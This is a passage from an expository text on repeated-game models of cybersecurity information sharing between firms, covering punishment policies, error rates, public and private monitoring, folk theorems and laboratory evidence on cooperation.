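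Under tit-for-tat, a mistake makes the firms take turns withholding rather than stop sharing permanently. If firm 1's report gets stuck in legal review in March, firm 2 withholds in April, while firm 1, which received a report in March, shares. In May firm 1 withholds and firm 2 shares, and they keep alternating until another mistake, which may bring them back to sharing or leave both withholding. In the long run mistakes turn sharing into withholding as often as the reverse, so each firm shares half the time. It gains 10 in half the periods and loses 4 in half, an average of 3 per period instead of the 6 it would get if both always shared.

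Rarer mistakes delay the decline but do not change that average. At a mistake rate of 5 per cent, two firms that start out sharing can expect about 4 each in the tenth period, and at δ = 0.9 the whole relationship is worth about 44. In a short relationship with few mistakes, tit-for-tat may do little harm.

### Generous tit-for-tat

One remedy is *generous tit-for-tat*, in which a firm always shares after its partner has shared, and still shares with some probability g after its partner has withheld. Fudenberg and colleagues trace the idea to Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, mathematicians who study how cooperation evolves.

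If g is one half, a single mistake leads to one more withheld report on average, because the chances of a first retaliation (one half), a second (one quarter) and so on add up to 1. Two such firms with a 5 per cent error rate average about 5.5 a period, close to the 6 they would get without mistakes.

Forgiveness also makes withholding cheaper, so g cannot be too high. When a firm shares, it raises the probability that its partner shares next period from g to 1. The gain is (1 − g) × G, one period later. Sharing is worthwhile if δ(1 − g)G ≥ L, which gives

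g ≤ 1 − L / (δG).

With δ = 0.9, a firm can forgive at most 56 per cent of offences. The limit falls to 20 per cent at δ = 0.5 and to zero, which is ordinary tit-for-tat, at δ = 0.4. The 5 per cent error rate lowers the limit at δ = 0.9 to about 51 per cent, because a partner is slightly less likely to respond to what the firm meant to do.

The credibility problem remains. As under tit-for-tat, if g is below the limit, a firm does better by always sharing than by ever retaliating. A firm is willing to follow the policy exactly only if g equals the limit, because it is then indifferent between sharing and withholding after every history. In practice a firm might commit in advance through a written rule that the security team applies without asking each time whether doing so benefits the firm.

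A security team is unlikely to toss a coin to decide whether to forgive each missing report. It could achieve much the same effect by sending half its usual reports for a month, if the gains and losses from sharing are proportional to the number of reports. Forgiving every second offence would be less effective, because the partner could work out which offences would go unpunished.

### Win-stay, lose-shift and short suspensions

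Another policy, *win-stay, lose-shift*, tells a firm to repeat its last choice if the other firm shared and to change it if the other withheld. The firm therefore shares if both made the same choice last period and withholds otherwise. If both firms follow this policy and firm 1 withholds while firm 2 shares, both withhold in the next period and then share again in the one after.

A firm that withholds gets 10 now and 0 in the suspended period, where it would have got 6 in both. From then on nothing is different. Sharing is at least as good if 6 + 6δ ≥ 10, or in general

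δ ≥ L / (G − L),

which is 0.67 in the example. The punishment is credible at the same δ. A firm that shared during the suspension would pay 4 for nothing, and its choice would no longer match its partner's, so the suspension would last another period. The weakness of the policy is that a single lost period has to outweigh the saving. If L were above 5, half of G, no firm would be patient enough.

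With a 5 per cent error rate, two firms that follow win-stay, lose-shift earn an average payoff of about 5.2 per period. But mistakes weaken the link between what a firm intends and what happens next, so the δ the strategy needs rises to 0.82.

| Policy | δ needed without mistakes | δ needed with 5% mistakes | Would a firm carry out the punishment? | What follows one mistake | Long-run average per period with 5% mistakes | In practice |
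|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 0.40 | 0.46 | Yes | Both withhold for ever | 0.3 | Expulsion |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.40 | 0.44 | Only at the exact threshold | The firms take turns withholding until the next mistake | 3.0 | Matching contributions |
| Generous tit-for-tat, g = ½ | 0.80 | 0.89 | Only at the exact threshold | One more withheld report on average | 5.5 | Matching, with half of offences forgiven |
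| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.67 | 0.82 | Yes | Both withhold for one period, then share | 5.2 | One-period suspension |

(The 0.3 for grim trigger comes entirely from reports that firms send by accident after the breakdown.)

The policies that recover well from mistakes require firms to be the most patient, because quick recovery also weakens the penalty for deliberate withholding. A longer suspension is a good compromise. Naghizadeh and Liu suggest that firms might stop disclosing only after a certain number of suspected deviations, or only for a certain number of rounds. If one offence leads both firms to withhold for two periods and then share again, deliberate withholding is deterred when 4 ≤ 6δ + 6δ², so δ must be at least 0.46. A three-period suspension lowers the threshold to 0.42. Expulsion lowers it only a little further, to 0.40, and does far more harm when the offence was an accident.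 With a 5 per cent error rate, a two-period suspension still yields an average payoff of about 4.8.

### How people played with mistakes

Fudenberg and colleagues studied this problem by recruiting 384 people at Harvard to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma on computers, for earnings of about $22 each. After every round, the game continued with a probability of 7/8 (δ = 0.875), so games lasted about eight rounds on average. The players then changed partners and never met the same one twice. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each choice with a probability of 1/8. Players knew when their own choice had been reversed, but they saw only their partner's final move, not whether the partner had intended it. Much like these players, a bank that receives no report from its partner cannot tell whether the partner chose to withhold one.

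The researchers varied the ratio of the gain to the cost, G / L, between groups. At a ratio of 2.5, the payoffs were half those in the running example, with 3 each if both players shared, 5 for withholding alone and −2 for sharing alone. At 1.5, with so many mistakes, permanent withholding was the only equilibrium. The two choices had neutral labels. The results below come from the last four games of each session, when the players had had some practice.

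Players shared 32 per cent of the time at a ratio of 1.5, 49 per cent at 2, 61 per cent at 2.5 and 59 per cent at 4. Having an equilibrium with sharing clearly helped, but players still often withheld. About 14 per cent of players at the ratio of 2.5 seem to have withheld throughout, although this earned them less than almost any other strategy. Some of them hardly ever tried sharing, so they could not find out that sharing would have earned them more.

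Most players were slow to punish. At a ratio of 2.5, they kept sharing 67 per cent of the time immediately after their partner first withheld, and many said afterwards that they had assumed it was an error. When they did punish, they returned to sharing in about a third of the rounds that followed. The researchers also estimated which strategies best fitted each player's choices. The most common at this ratio, fitting 24 per cent of players, was a patient version of grim trigger that stops sharing permanently only after three consecutive rounds in which either player has withheld. Another 17 per cent withheld once after their partner had withheld twice in a row. Ordinary grim trigger fitted 11 per cent and tit-for-tat 9 per cent. There was no sign of win-stay, lose-shift, which at this ratio and error rate is not an equilibrium at any level of patience.

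In simulations with the estimated mix of players and a ratio of 2.5, the best strategy in use was to withhold twice after two offences in a row, which earned 14.72 points per game. Tit-for-tat earned 14.64, grim trigger 12.33 and permanent withholding 11.33. These results are strong evidence against grim trigger, but they give the lenient strategies only a tiny advantage over tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat probably avoided its usual cycles of retaliation because the games were short and many partners were forgiving. A player who withheld in the first round and then punished only after two offences in a row would have earned 14.87, about 1 per cent more than the best strategy in use, but nobody seems to have tried this.

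Mistakes made players more lenient. With a ratio of 4, they overlooked a first offence 42 per cent of the time when there were no mistakes and 77 per cent of the time when the error rate was 1/16. Overall sharing was 78 per cent without mistakes and 82 per cent at an error rate of 1/16, but it dropped to 59 per cent at 1/8.

Mistakes can turn a lenient policy into an equilibrium. One version of grim trigger ends sharing only after two consecutive periods in which somebody has withheld. If mistakes never happen, a firm can withhold once and go unpunished as long as it shares in the next period. Mistakes make withholding once riskier, because an accident in the next period would end the relationship. At a ratio of 4 and a δ of 0.875, Fudenberg and colleagues calculate that this policy is an equilibrium if the error rate lies between about 3 and 28 per cent.

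FORRT's replication record lists one replication of *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, which succeeded. How far the experiment applies to firms is less certain. The players took 1.3 seconds on average to decide and could not ask their partner what had happened. A company's decision to stop sharing would pass through several people, any of whom could call the partner and ask.

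### Strategies bred by computer

Researchers can let strategies compete and evolve instead of watching people play. A *genetic algorithm* starts with a population of random strategies, makes them play each other, and forms the next generation by combining the more successful ones and adding small random changes. *The Exploitation of Cooperation in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* uses this method, following Axelrod. Each strategy's score depended on the rest of the current population, so what counted as success changed as the population evolved. Populations nearly always stabilised within about 250 generations, and cooperation almost always became the dominant strategy.

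That result depends on how predictable the other players are. *Critical dynamics in the evolution of stochastic strategies for the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2010) reports that strategies evolved to cooperate when players could predict their opponents well enough, and to defect in uncertain environments. This fits the arithmetic above, in which every policy requires more patience when the error rate is higher.

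Vakilinia, Louis and Sengupta applied the genetic approach to threat sharing in *Evolving sharing strategies in cybersecurity information exchange framework*, a poster listed in SIGEVO's *TOC GECCO Posters 2017* (2017), the contents page of a conference on evolutionary computing. Tosh (2016), in *Market Based Models for CYBersecurity information EXchange (CYBEX)*, models firms that learn from their own past choices whether taking part in an exchange is worthwhile. These firms need not work out an equilibrium in advance, which is probably closer to how a security department behaves. But an evolved strategy depends on the payoffs and opponents in the simulation, so the fact that simulated firms settle on sharing is weak evidence about real ones.

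### Putting a policy into an agreement

To allow for accidents, two banks might agree to suspend each other only after two missed monthly reports in a row. If no accidents occurred, a calculating partner would withhold its report every second month. Its payoff would alternate between 10 and 6, averaging 8, while the payoff of the bank that kept to the agreement would alternate between −4 and 6, averaging 1.

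Counting missed reports over a longer period closes most of this gap. Suppose the agreement allows two missed reports in any calendar year and suspends a firm at the third. A firm that always intends to share but accidentally misses 5 per cent of its reports would be suspended in about one year out of fifty. A firm that withheld every second month would be suspended by June at the latest. It could still deliberately withhold two reports a year, but each would leave it less room for accidental misses. Fudenberg and colleagues looked for players who stopped cooperating once their partner had withheld more than a certain fraction of the time. They found no significant number of them, but games of eight rounds give players few observations from which to judge that fraction.

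The easiest improvement may be to ask a partner about a missing report before punishing it. If a phone call clears up four out of five accidental lapses before they count as defections, the effective error rate falls from 5 to 1 per cent, and cooperation lasts about fifty periods instead of ten, even under grim trigger. The partner can send the report late or explain that it had nothing to report that month, but a firm that withheld on purpose can give the same explanation.

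## When nobody can see what a firm withholds

A bank that reports nothing in March may have withheld a breach or had none to report, and its partner cannot tell which. Grim trigger, tit-for-tat and the other policies described above rely on each firm seeing exactly what the other did. If a partner can only guess, it may fail to punish a firm that withholds, or punish one that shares everything.

Counting reports is a poor way to tell whether a firm is withholding. Suppose a bank shares everything it finds but has something to report in only six months out of ten. A partner that treats every silent month as withholding will wrongly suspect the bank in the other four. A bank that does withhold can send trivial data every month, such as addresses copied from a public list, and the count will make it look better than the bank that shares everything.

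A firm learns little from its own results either. The gain G = 10 is an average over many periods, and in most of them no attack gets through anyway. After a breach, a bank usually cannot tell whether its partner knew about the attack beforehand, and if no breach occurs, it cannot tell whether a partner's report prevented one. Naghizadeh and Liu assume that a firm's payoff adds nothing to its other evidence about the others' choices.

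Evidence that a firm is withholding information comes from outside the firm. A bank might find its partner's customer records for sale online, or notice that one of the partner's servers is sending out malware, when the partner has reported nothing. Naghizadeh and Liu count an undisclosed breach, an unreported security flaw or an invented incident as evidence against a firm. Such evidence can mislead, because a firm may have reported nothing only because it had not noticed the breach.

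### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

Two probabilities describe the quality of the evidence. The *detection rate*, α, is the probability that an assessor concludes a firm withheld when it did. The *false-alarm rate*, ε, is the probability that the assessor concludes a firm withheld when it shared. With perfect observation, α = 1 and ε = 0. The running example now uses α = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, which, like G and L, are values chosen for illustration.

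Naghizadeh and Liu assume that α is above one half and ε is below it. They expect ε to be small because a false alarm occurs only when an outsider sees a flaw or breach that the firm has missed, and firms usually know their own systems better than outsiders do.

Even fairly good evidence leads to many false accusations. Suppose a firm withholds in 10 periods out of 100. The assessor catches 8 of those, but it also raises a false alarm in 9 of the 90 periods in which the firm shared, so more than half of its accusations are wrong. If the firm always shares, every accusation is wrong. An agreement that gets everyone to share therefore has to punish firms that everyone believes to be innocent, because otherwise the threat of punishment would not deter firms from withholding.

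Whether firms will do this depends on who sees the evidence. Under *public monitoring*, all firms see the same judgement, for example because a government body or research group publishes it. Under *private monitoring*, each firm forms its own judgement of the others, which nobody else sees. Naghizadeh and Liu also assume that private judgements are independent, so firm 1 is no more likely to misjudge firm 2 when firm 2 misjudges firm 1.

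### Private judgements about a partner

The two-stage game described earlier is a simple example of the difficulty with private judgements. The firms can reserve the better of two business partnerships for a partner that shared, but if they choose different partnerships, they get nothing from the second stage.

Naghizadeh and Liu find that when the firms' judgements are private and independent, no equilibrium in pure strategies (strategies without deliberate randomness) makes both firms share. If one did, firm 1 would be certain that firm 2 had shared, so it would dismiss a bad judgement as a false alarm. It also could not use its judgement to infer what firm 2 thought of it, or therefore which partnership firm 2 was going to choose. Firm 1 would then have no reason to act on its judgement, and firm 2 could foresee this and withhold without risk.

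A *mixed strategy*, in which a firm chooses at random with set probabilities, can sustain sharing some of the time. Each firm shares with probability β, then chooses the good partnership only if it shared and its judgement of the other is good. Because each firm sometimes withholds, a bad judgement of the other is believable. With α = 0.8, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.9, a good partnership worth 12 and a poor one worth 4, β is 0.71, so both firms share at the same time in about half of cases.

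This plan does not work for every set of payoffs. If the partnerships were worth 8 and 2, β would have to be 0.91 to make sharing worthwhile. A firm with a bad judgement of its partner would then still think it 57 per cent likely that the partner had shared. It would choose the good partnership anyway, and the penalty for withholding would disappear.

A longer relationship does not solve the problem if the firms rely on grim trigger. Suppose each firm plans to share until it forms a bad judgement of the other, then withhold for ever. Firm 2 is certain to share in the first period, so if firm 1 forms a bad judgement in that period, it knows the judgement is mistaken. Firm 1 is then in the same position as if the judgement had been good. If sharing is the better choice after a good judgement, it is also better after a bad one, and firm 1 will not carry out its threat to withhold.

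Firms could again make bad judgements believable by withholding at random. But Compte (2002), in *On failing to cooperate when monitoring is private*, proved that this does not help patient firms if they never resume sharing once they start withholding. In any such equilibrium, the payoff comes arbitrarily close to the worst that the two firms can impose on each other, which is 0 in the running example. Naghizadeh and Liu note that this is true even when the judgements are highly informative.

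Roughly speaking, a patient firm loses only 4 by sharing once more with a partner that has stopped, but may lose years of sharing by giving up on one that has not. It will therefore withhold for ever only when it is almost sure that its partner has already stopped. Firms can be that sure after one or two bad judgements only if sharing was unlikely from the start.

### A monitor whose judgements everyone sees

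Suppose instead that a monitor publishes its judgement of both firms after every period. The simplest policy is to share until the monitor criticises either firm and then withhold for ever.

If both firms share, the monitor clears both with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The value V of the relationship to each firm is then 6 now plus an 81 per cent chance of having V again next period:

V = 6 + 0.81δV, so V = 6 / (1 − 0.81δ).

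A firm that withholds gets 10 now, but the chance that the monitor clears both falls to 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Sharing is at least as good if

6 + 0.81δV ≥ 10 + 0.18δV,

which requires δ ≥ 0.57, compared with 0.40 when the firms can see everything.

Firms are now willing to carry out the punishment. Both know that the accused firm is probably innocent, but both have seen the monitor's announcement and each expects the other to withhold because of it, so withholding is the best reply. Naghizadeh and Liu find that the monitor helps even if it uses the same imperfect technology as the firms, because everyone sees the same result.

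But this policy loses most of the value of sharing. Even though no firm withholds on purpose, false alarms end the relationship after about five periods on average. At δ = 0.9, the policy is worth about 22 to each firm instead of 60, equivalent to a steady 2.2 per period instead of 6. With poorer evidence, such as α = 0.6 and ε = 0.3, no firm would be patient enough for the policy to work.

If both firms withhold for only two periods after each criticism, the average payoff at δ = 0.9 rises to 4.5, although δ must then be at least about 0.75. The remaining loss comes from punishing both firms when the monitor has usually criticised only one.

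### Telling one firm's withholding from another's

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin proved in 1994 that patient players can avoid nearly all of this loss if the public evidence is informative enough. Their folk theorem sets two conditions, which are easiest to see from the probabilities of what the monitor will announce in the running example:

| | Criticises both | Criticises only firm 1 | Criticises only firm 2 | Clears both |
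|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both share | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Only firm 1 withholds | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Only firm 2 withholds | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

*Individual full rank* means that any change in a firm's behaviour changes these probabilities. A monitor meets this condition whenever α differs from ε. *Pairwise full rank* means that withholding by firm 1 changes the probabilities differently from withholding by firm 2, so the announcements indicate which firm withheld. This requires that no row of the table be a linear combination of the other two.

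A monitor that announced only whether at least one firm looked bad would meet individual full rank but not pairwise full rank. It would report that at least one looked bad with probability 0.19 if both shared and 0.82 if one withheld, regardless of which. The firms could therefore only punish both or neither. Using pure strategies, they could average at most about 4.8 each, however patient they were. An ISAC that knew only the total amount of information it had received would have a similar problem.

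A monitor that judges each firm by name meets both conditions, and Naghizadeh and Liu show that this holds for any number of firms. Sufficiently patient firms can therefore come close to full sharing by basing their decisions only on the monitor's announcements.

The method is to move future payoffs from one firm to the other instead of destroying them. If the monitor criticises only firm 1, firm 1's future payoffs fall by an amount T and firm 2's rise by the same amount. If it criticises both or neither, nothing changes. When both firms share, each is as likely to gain T as to lose it. When firm 1 withholds, it loses T with probability 0.72 and gains T with probability 0.02, an expected loss of 0.7T. This outweighs the 4 that it saves if

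T ≥ L / (α − ε) = 4 / 0.7 ≈ 5.7.

Economists call this a normalised transfer because it is measured in units of today's payoff. Better evidence makes it smaller. It would be 4.3 with α = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, and 13.3 with α = 0.6 and ε = 0.3.

### Paying by sharing alone

Firms can make such a transfer with threat information instead of money. If the monitor criticises only firm 1, firm 1 shares in the next period while firm 2 withholds. Firm 1 then gets −4 and firm 2 gets 10, instead of 6 each. Both firms then go back to sharing, unless the monitor has criticised firm 1 again, in which case it shares alone for another period.

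The penalty is an imperfect transfer, because firm 1 loses 10 and firm 2 gains only 4, but false alarms do not trigger it very often. In the long run one period in six is a penalty period, in which the firms together earn 6 instead of 12, so each averages 5.5 per period. The policy works if δ is at least 0.59, only slightly more than permanent withholding requires.

| Response to the monitor's criticism | δ needed | Average payoff at δ = 0.9 |
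|---|---|---|
| Both firms withhold for ever | 0.57 | 2.2 |
| Both firms withhold for two periods | 0.75 | 4.5 |
| A firm criticised alone shares alone until the monitor clears it | 0.59 | 5.5 |
| A firm criticised alone pays the other 5.7 in money | 0.49 | 6.0 |

In the last row, sharing ends forever if a firm refuses to pay. A firm will then pay as long as the value it gets from all future sharing, 6δ / (1 − δ), is more than 5.7.

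Naghizadeh and Liu assume that everyone knows α and ε. In practice a monitor would struggle to estimate them, because it rarely learns which firms withheld. Sharing alone leaves a good margin for error, because at δ = 0.9 the penalty still deters withholding even if the true detection rate is only 0.55. A money payment set at exactly 5.7 would stop working if α fell below 0.8, so firms unsure of α would need to set it higher.

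The monitor must also be honest, and transfers give firms a reason to influence it. When the penalty is to share alone and δ is 0.9, a firm facing criticism would pay up to 9.4 to prevent it, and its partner would pay up to 4.4 to cause it. A monitor that sells security services to one of the firms would be a poor choice.

### Firms that report on each other

Without a monitor, firms can still announce their private judgements, for instance in an ISAC's forum. In *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, Matsushima and Kandori (1998) studied this in markets where firms suspect each other of secret price cuts. A firm with low sales may suspect a rival of cheating while others with higher sales do not, and this disagreement makes it hard to coordinate a response. Matsushima and Kandori constructed equilibria in which players voluntarily announce what they have observed, and proved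 folk theorems for these equilibria.

The difficulty is making the announcements honest. If firm 2 received 5.7 whenever it accused firm 1, it would accuse firm 1 every time. The solution is to ensure that a firm's announcement never affects its own payoff, so it has nothing to gain by lying.

Three firms, A, B and C, could arrange this in a circle. If C judges A to have withheld, A pays 5.7 to B. If A judges B to have withheld, B pays C, and if B judges C to have withheld, C pays A. Withholding raises the probability that a firm pays from 0.1 to 0.8, which costs the firm 4 on average, as much as it saves by withholding. When all three share, each expects to pay as much as it receives. A firm's own announcement does not affect what it pays or receives.

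The folk theorem that Naghizadeh and Liu take from Matsushima and Kandori requires at least three firms for a similar reason. The group must rely on another firm to decide which of two firms has withheld. Naghizadeh and Liu show that judgements with the error rates α and ε meet the theorem's conditions, so patient firms that announce their judgements can again come close to full sharing.

Two firms on their own can use a cruder version in which an accused firm pays 5.7 to a charity instead of to its accuser. Neither firm then profits from a false accusation, but the money leaves the partnership. False alarms cost each firm 0.1 × 5.7 ≈ 0.6 per period, so each averages 5.4. In theory, two firms can do better if they are very patient. Sugaya proved in *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (2012) that, with communication, individual full rank is enough to sustain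 any feasible outcome that is better for all players than an equilibrium of the stage game.

These results rule out lies by a firm acting alone, but not collusion. In the circle, B and C could agree that C will accuse A every month and split the 5.7 with B. A then pays whether or not it shares, so it has no reason to share. A could also offer C a bribe of 3 for a favourable judgement, which would leave both better off and remove A's reason to share. Competitors that meet regularly in an ISAC have many chances to make such deals.

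Honesty is also fragile because it relies on firms being indifferent between lying and telling the truth. Barton (2026), in *(Ab)using Indifference*, proved that once players' preferences are even slightly private, their choices do not depend on private information that does not affect those preferences. Suppose C mildly dislikes accusing A, a good customer, and nobody else knows how strong this dislike is. C will then announce a good judgement of A every month, whatever it has seen.

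Barton's result does not apply if the firms' information is slightly correlated. Suppose B and C both judge A partly from the same evidence, such as a leaked database. Each then has some idea of what the other will announce, and the group can reward announcements that match. Naghizadeh and Liu also note that correlated judgements can make honesty strictly better than lying. The reward must outweigh private motives, such as C's wish to keep a customer.

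Firms may find it easier to announce punishments than to announce their judgements about a partner. Naghizadeh and Liu cite Park's 2011 study of trade agreements, in which parties can announce sanctions publicly. If a bank tells its partner that it is suspending reports for two months, both know that a punishment has begun, even if they disagree about whether the partner deserved it.

### Sharing with neither a monitor nor announcements

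Compte's negative result applies to policies that never return to sharing. Later research found other policies that work with private judgements alone, including some in which a firm does not need to know what its partner believes. Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2004), in *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, study equilibria in which a player's strategy is optimal whatever the other player has seen, and show that each player needs to switch between only two modes of behaviour.

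In the running example, at δ = 0.9, a firm following the policy starts by sharing. Each time it judges its partner to have withheld, it switches to withholding with probability 15 per cent. While it is withholding, it switches back to sharing with the same probability each time it judges its partner to have shared. These probabilities make the partner indifferent between sharing and withholding in every period, so the partner is willing to follow the same policy. Each firm averages 5.4, and the policy is possible whenever δ is at least 0.57.

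In theory, two firms that rely only on their own imperfect judgements can therefore do almost as well as two firms with a public monitor. *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Ely and Välimäki, 1999) had already used simple randomising strategies of this type to prove a folk theorem for patient players whose signals are accurate enough.

I expect two banks would find this policy much harder to follow in practice than a public one, for the same reason that generous tit-for-tat was hard to justify.

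If the true detection rate is 0.75 instead of 0.8, the partner is no longer indifferent and does better by always withholding. If the firm switches to withholding slightly more readily than it needs to, the partner strictly prefers to share, but then the firm has no reason to punish it.

Barton's argument about indifference also rules out belief-free equilibria with any sharing once preferences are slightly private. *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria* finds that essentially no belief-free equilibrium is evolutionarily stable, so small changes in how potential opponents behave can undermine them.

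### Judging a partner over many periods

A firm can also reduce its errors by collecting evidence for longer before it acts. *Repeated Games with Correlated Private Monitoring and Secret Price Cuts* (Matsushima, 2002) describes *review strategies*, which divide time into long phases. Each player counts the bad signs it sees during a phase. If the count passes a threshold, the player is likely to punish the other player in the next phase.

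Suppose two banks review each other every 20 periods. A bank that always shares can expect 2 bad judgements, and one that always withholds, 16. If 7 or more bad judgements fail the review, a bank that always shares fails about once in 400 reviews. A bank could still withhold once or twice between reviews at little risk, so the threshold and the penalty have to be set carefully. The banks also need a high δ, since the penalty may be 20 periods away.

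Matsushima (2004) used this approach in *Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* to prove a folk theorem for the two-player prisoner's dilemma without communication and without any condition on how accurate the signals are. The theorem applies directly to the two-firm sharing game and implies that very patient firms can get close to 6 each.

But the proof requires independent signals. Suppose each bank finds more evidence against the other in months with many attacks, whether or not either has withheld. A bank that forms several bad judgements early in a phase can then guess that its partner has formed bad judgements about it too. It expects to fail its partner's review whatever it does, so it may as well stop sharing. Yamamoto (2012) extended the folk theorem to prisoner's dilemmas with more than two players and showed that it still holds when signals depart slightly from independence. Matsushima's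 2002 paper allows larger departures, provided that players can receive many different signals and so can find a bad sign whose frequency does not depend on the shared cause.

Correlation between the firms' judgements can also help, because private monitoring is almost public when those judgements nearly always agree. Mailath and Morris (2006), in *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring*, show that players can then always stay coordinated by using policies that depend only on a fixed number of recent signals. A two-period suspension can meet this condition if the firms write it carefully. Grim trigger does not, because one disagreement about whether somebody withheld can affect it for ever.

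The most general result is from Sugaya (2011), *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*. The folk theorem holds for almost all signal structures in which each player can receive enough different signals, even if the signals are not independent or accurate and the players do not communicate. Sugaya (2022), under the same title, gives the result for two players.

In a game with two players and two choices, the 2011 proof requires at least six possible signals per player, so a bank would need to score its partner's openness on a scale such as one to six rather than record only "shared" or "withheld". The strategies are far more complicated than any a security team would adopt. Players review each other over long phases and communicate through their actions, which for two banks would mean sharing or withholding reports as a code. The theorem shows that private monitoring does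 not rule out sharing, but it offers little guidance on how to write an agreement.

Communication can still help firms with a given level of patience. In *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, Awaya and Krishna (2019) derive a limit on what players can achieve without communication, which depends on their patience and the quality of monitoring. They show that communication can take players beyond this limit.

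### How patient the firms have to be

Folk theorems show that some δ below 1 is high enough, but they do not give its value. Naghizadeh and Liu leave open how the required δ depends on α and ε. The thresholds in the table above cover only four policies and one pair of error rates.

Patience can partly make up for weak evidence, and vice versa. *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) derives a limit on the strength of players' incentives, based on discounting, the precision of monitoring and how much payoffs vary. Firms with frequent incidents have a higher δ, as found earlier, but the monitor has less time to gather evidence before each judgement. If it has a month instead of a year, α and ε will probably move closer together, which cancels some of the benefit of the higher δ.

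Monitoring also costs money, which Naghizadeh and Liu leave out of their model. A monitor could reduce this cost by checking firms at random. If it checked each firm in one period out of four, the transfer would have to be four times as large, about 23 instead of 5.7, and firms would need a δ of 0.79 instead of 0.49 to be willing to pay it. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, prove a folk theorem for random audits of this kind, provided that patience and information increase enough as the group grows.

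When firms do the checking themselves, each has to decide whether it is worth the expense. A bank that is sure its partner shares has no obvious reason to pay for an investigation, but once it stops investigating, the partner can safely withhold. Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi (2004) nevertheless prove a folk theorem for players who must pay to observe each other accurately. In their model, firms can sustain sharing however much checking costs, though higher costs can require them to be more patient.

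## Trust and reputation

Before two banks exchange their first report, neither has seen how the other behaves. Each can rely on *trust*, its own belief about what the partner will do, and may also be able to look up the partner's *standing*, a record of past contributions visible to members of the sharing community. Garrido-Pelaz and colleagues draw much the same distinction between the subjective probability that somebody will do as expected and the opinions of those who have dealt with them before. A bank may trust a firm with no record because their security teams know each other, or distrust a competitor with an excellent record.

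Trusting a sharing partner means believing both that it will share in return and that it will not leak or misuse what it receives. A careless partner might send useful reports every month but forward everyone else's to people who should not have them.

### How sure a firm must be that its partner will share

Grim trigger supports sharing if both firms follow it, but a firm can rarely be certain that its partner does. Suppose firm 1 believes that its partner follows grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always withholds. Firm 1 can either follow grim trigger or always withhold.

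Sharing in the first period costs firm 1 the usual 4, whatever the partner does. If the partner follows grim trigger, both then go on sharing, and firm 1 gets 6 in every later period, which is worth 6δ / (1 − δ) today. If the partner always withholds, firm 1 stops after one period and has lost only the 4. Sharing is therefore worth trying if p × 6δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 4, or in general

p ≥ L(1 − δ) / (δ(G − L)).

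At δ = 0.9, firm 1 risks 4 for a chance of future sharing worth 54, so it should share even if it thinks there is only a 7 per cent chance that its partner will too. In a single exchange, no belief about its partner would justify sharing. The table also gives the threshold for a report that costs 8 to share, such as the details of a breach.

| δ | Belief needed if L = 4 | Belief needed if L = 8 |
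|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 100% | No belief is enough |
| 0.57 | 50% | No belief is enough |
| 0.75 | 22% | No belief is enough |
| 0.90 | 7% | 44% |
| 0.98 | 1% | 8% |

When δ is above 0.4, the choice between these two policies is a stag hunt, because each is an equilibrium if both firms follow it. Game theorists call an equilibrium strategy *risk dominant* if it is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to pick either strategy. Grim trigger is risk dominant when the belief it requires is 50 per cent or less, which means

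δ ≥ 2L / (G + L),

or 0.57 in the running example. Between 0.40 and 0.57, two firms could sustain sharing, but each would have to be fairly confident in the other before it began.

### When people share in the laboratory

In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) studied how often people share when sharing is possible in theory. Their 266 students each played between 23 and 77 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with a new randomly chosen partner for each. After every round, the game continued with a probability of either 1/2 or 3/4. If both players withheld, each got 25 points. If only one withheld, that player got 50 and the other got 12. If both shared, each got 32, 40 or 48, depending on the session.

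The 40-point version is very close to the running example. Grim trigger requires the same δ of 0.40 and is risk dominant above 0.61 instead of 0.57.

| Points each if both share | δ | δ that grim trigger needs | Belief needed | Players who shared in the first round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.50 | 0.72 | No belief is enough | 10% |
| 32 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 81% | 26% |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 72% | 19% |
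| 48 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 38% | 39% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 27% | 61% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 16% | 85% |

The confidence players need in their partners predicts these results better than patience does. With 48 points, a δ of 0.50 was 0.42 above the minimum, and 39 per cent of players shared. With 40 points, a δ of 0.75 was only 0.35 above the minimum, but 61 per cent shared because they needed less of this confidence.

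Players had to learn this. In the first game with 40 points, 54 per cent shared at δ = 0.50 and 37 per cent at δ = 0.75, the opposite of the overall pattern. Their experience with one partner also affected how they treated the next. In the version with 40 points and δ = 0.75, players were 34 percentage points more likely to open by sharing if their previous partner had done so. If firms behave similarly, a bank let down by one ISAC member could become less willing to share with the others.

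Risk dominance did not guarantee sharing. In three of the nine sessions where sharing was risk dominant, fewer players shared at the start of the last game than at the start of the first.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers and 2,415 participants. By the seventh game, 56 per cent of players shared in the first round where sharing was risk dominant, compared with 16 per cent where it was not. A large loss from sharing alone discouraged sharing even when players were patient. In one experiment with δ = 0.875, a player who shared alone lost a third of what each player gained when both shared, and 86 per cent of players shared. In another with the same δ, where sharing was also risk dominant, the loss was three and a half times that gain, and only about a third of players shared.

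These players could not talk before they chose, whereas two security teams normally would. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, calculates a different minimum δ for players who can talk, and finds that it helps predict when they share in the laboratory.

### Starting with small disclosures

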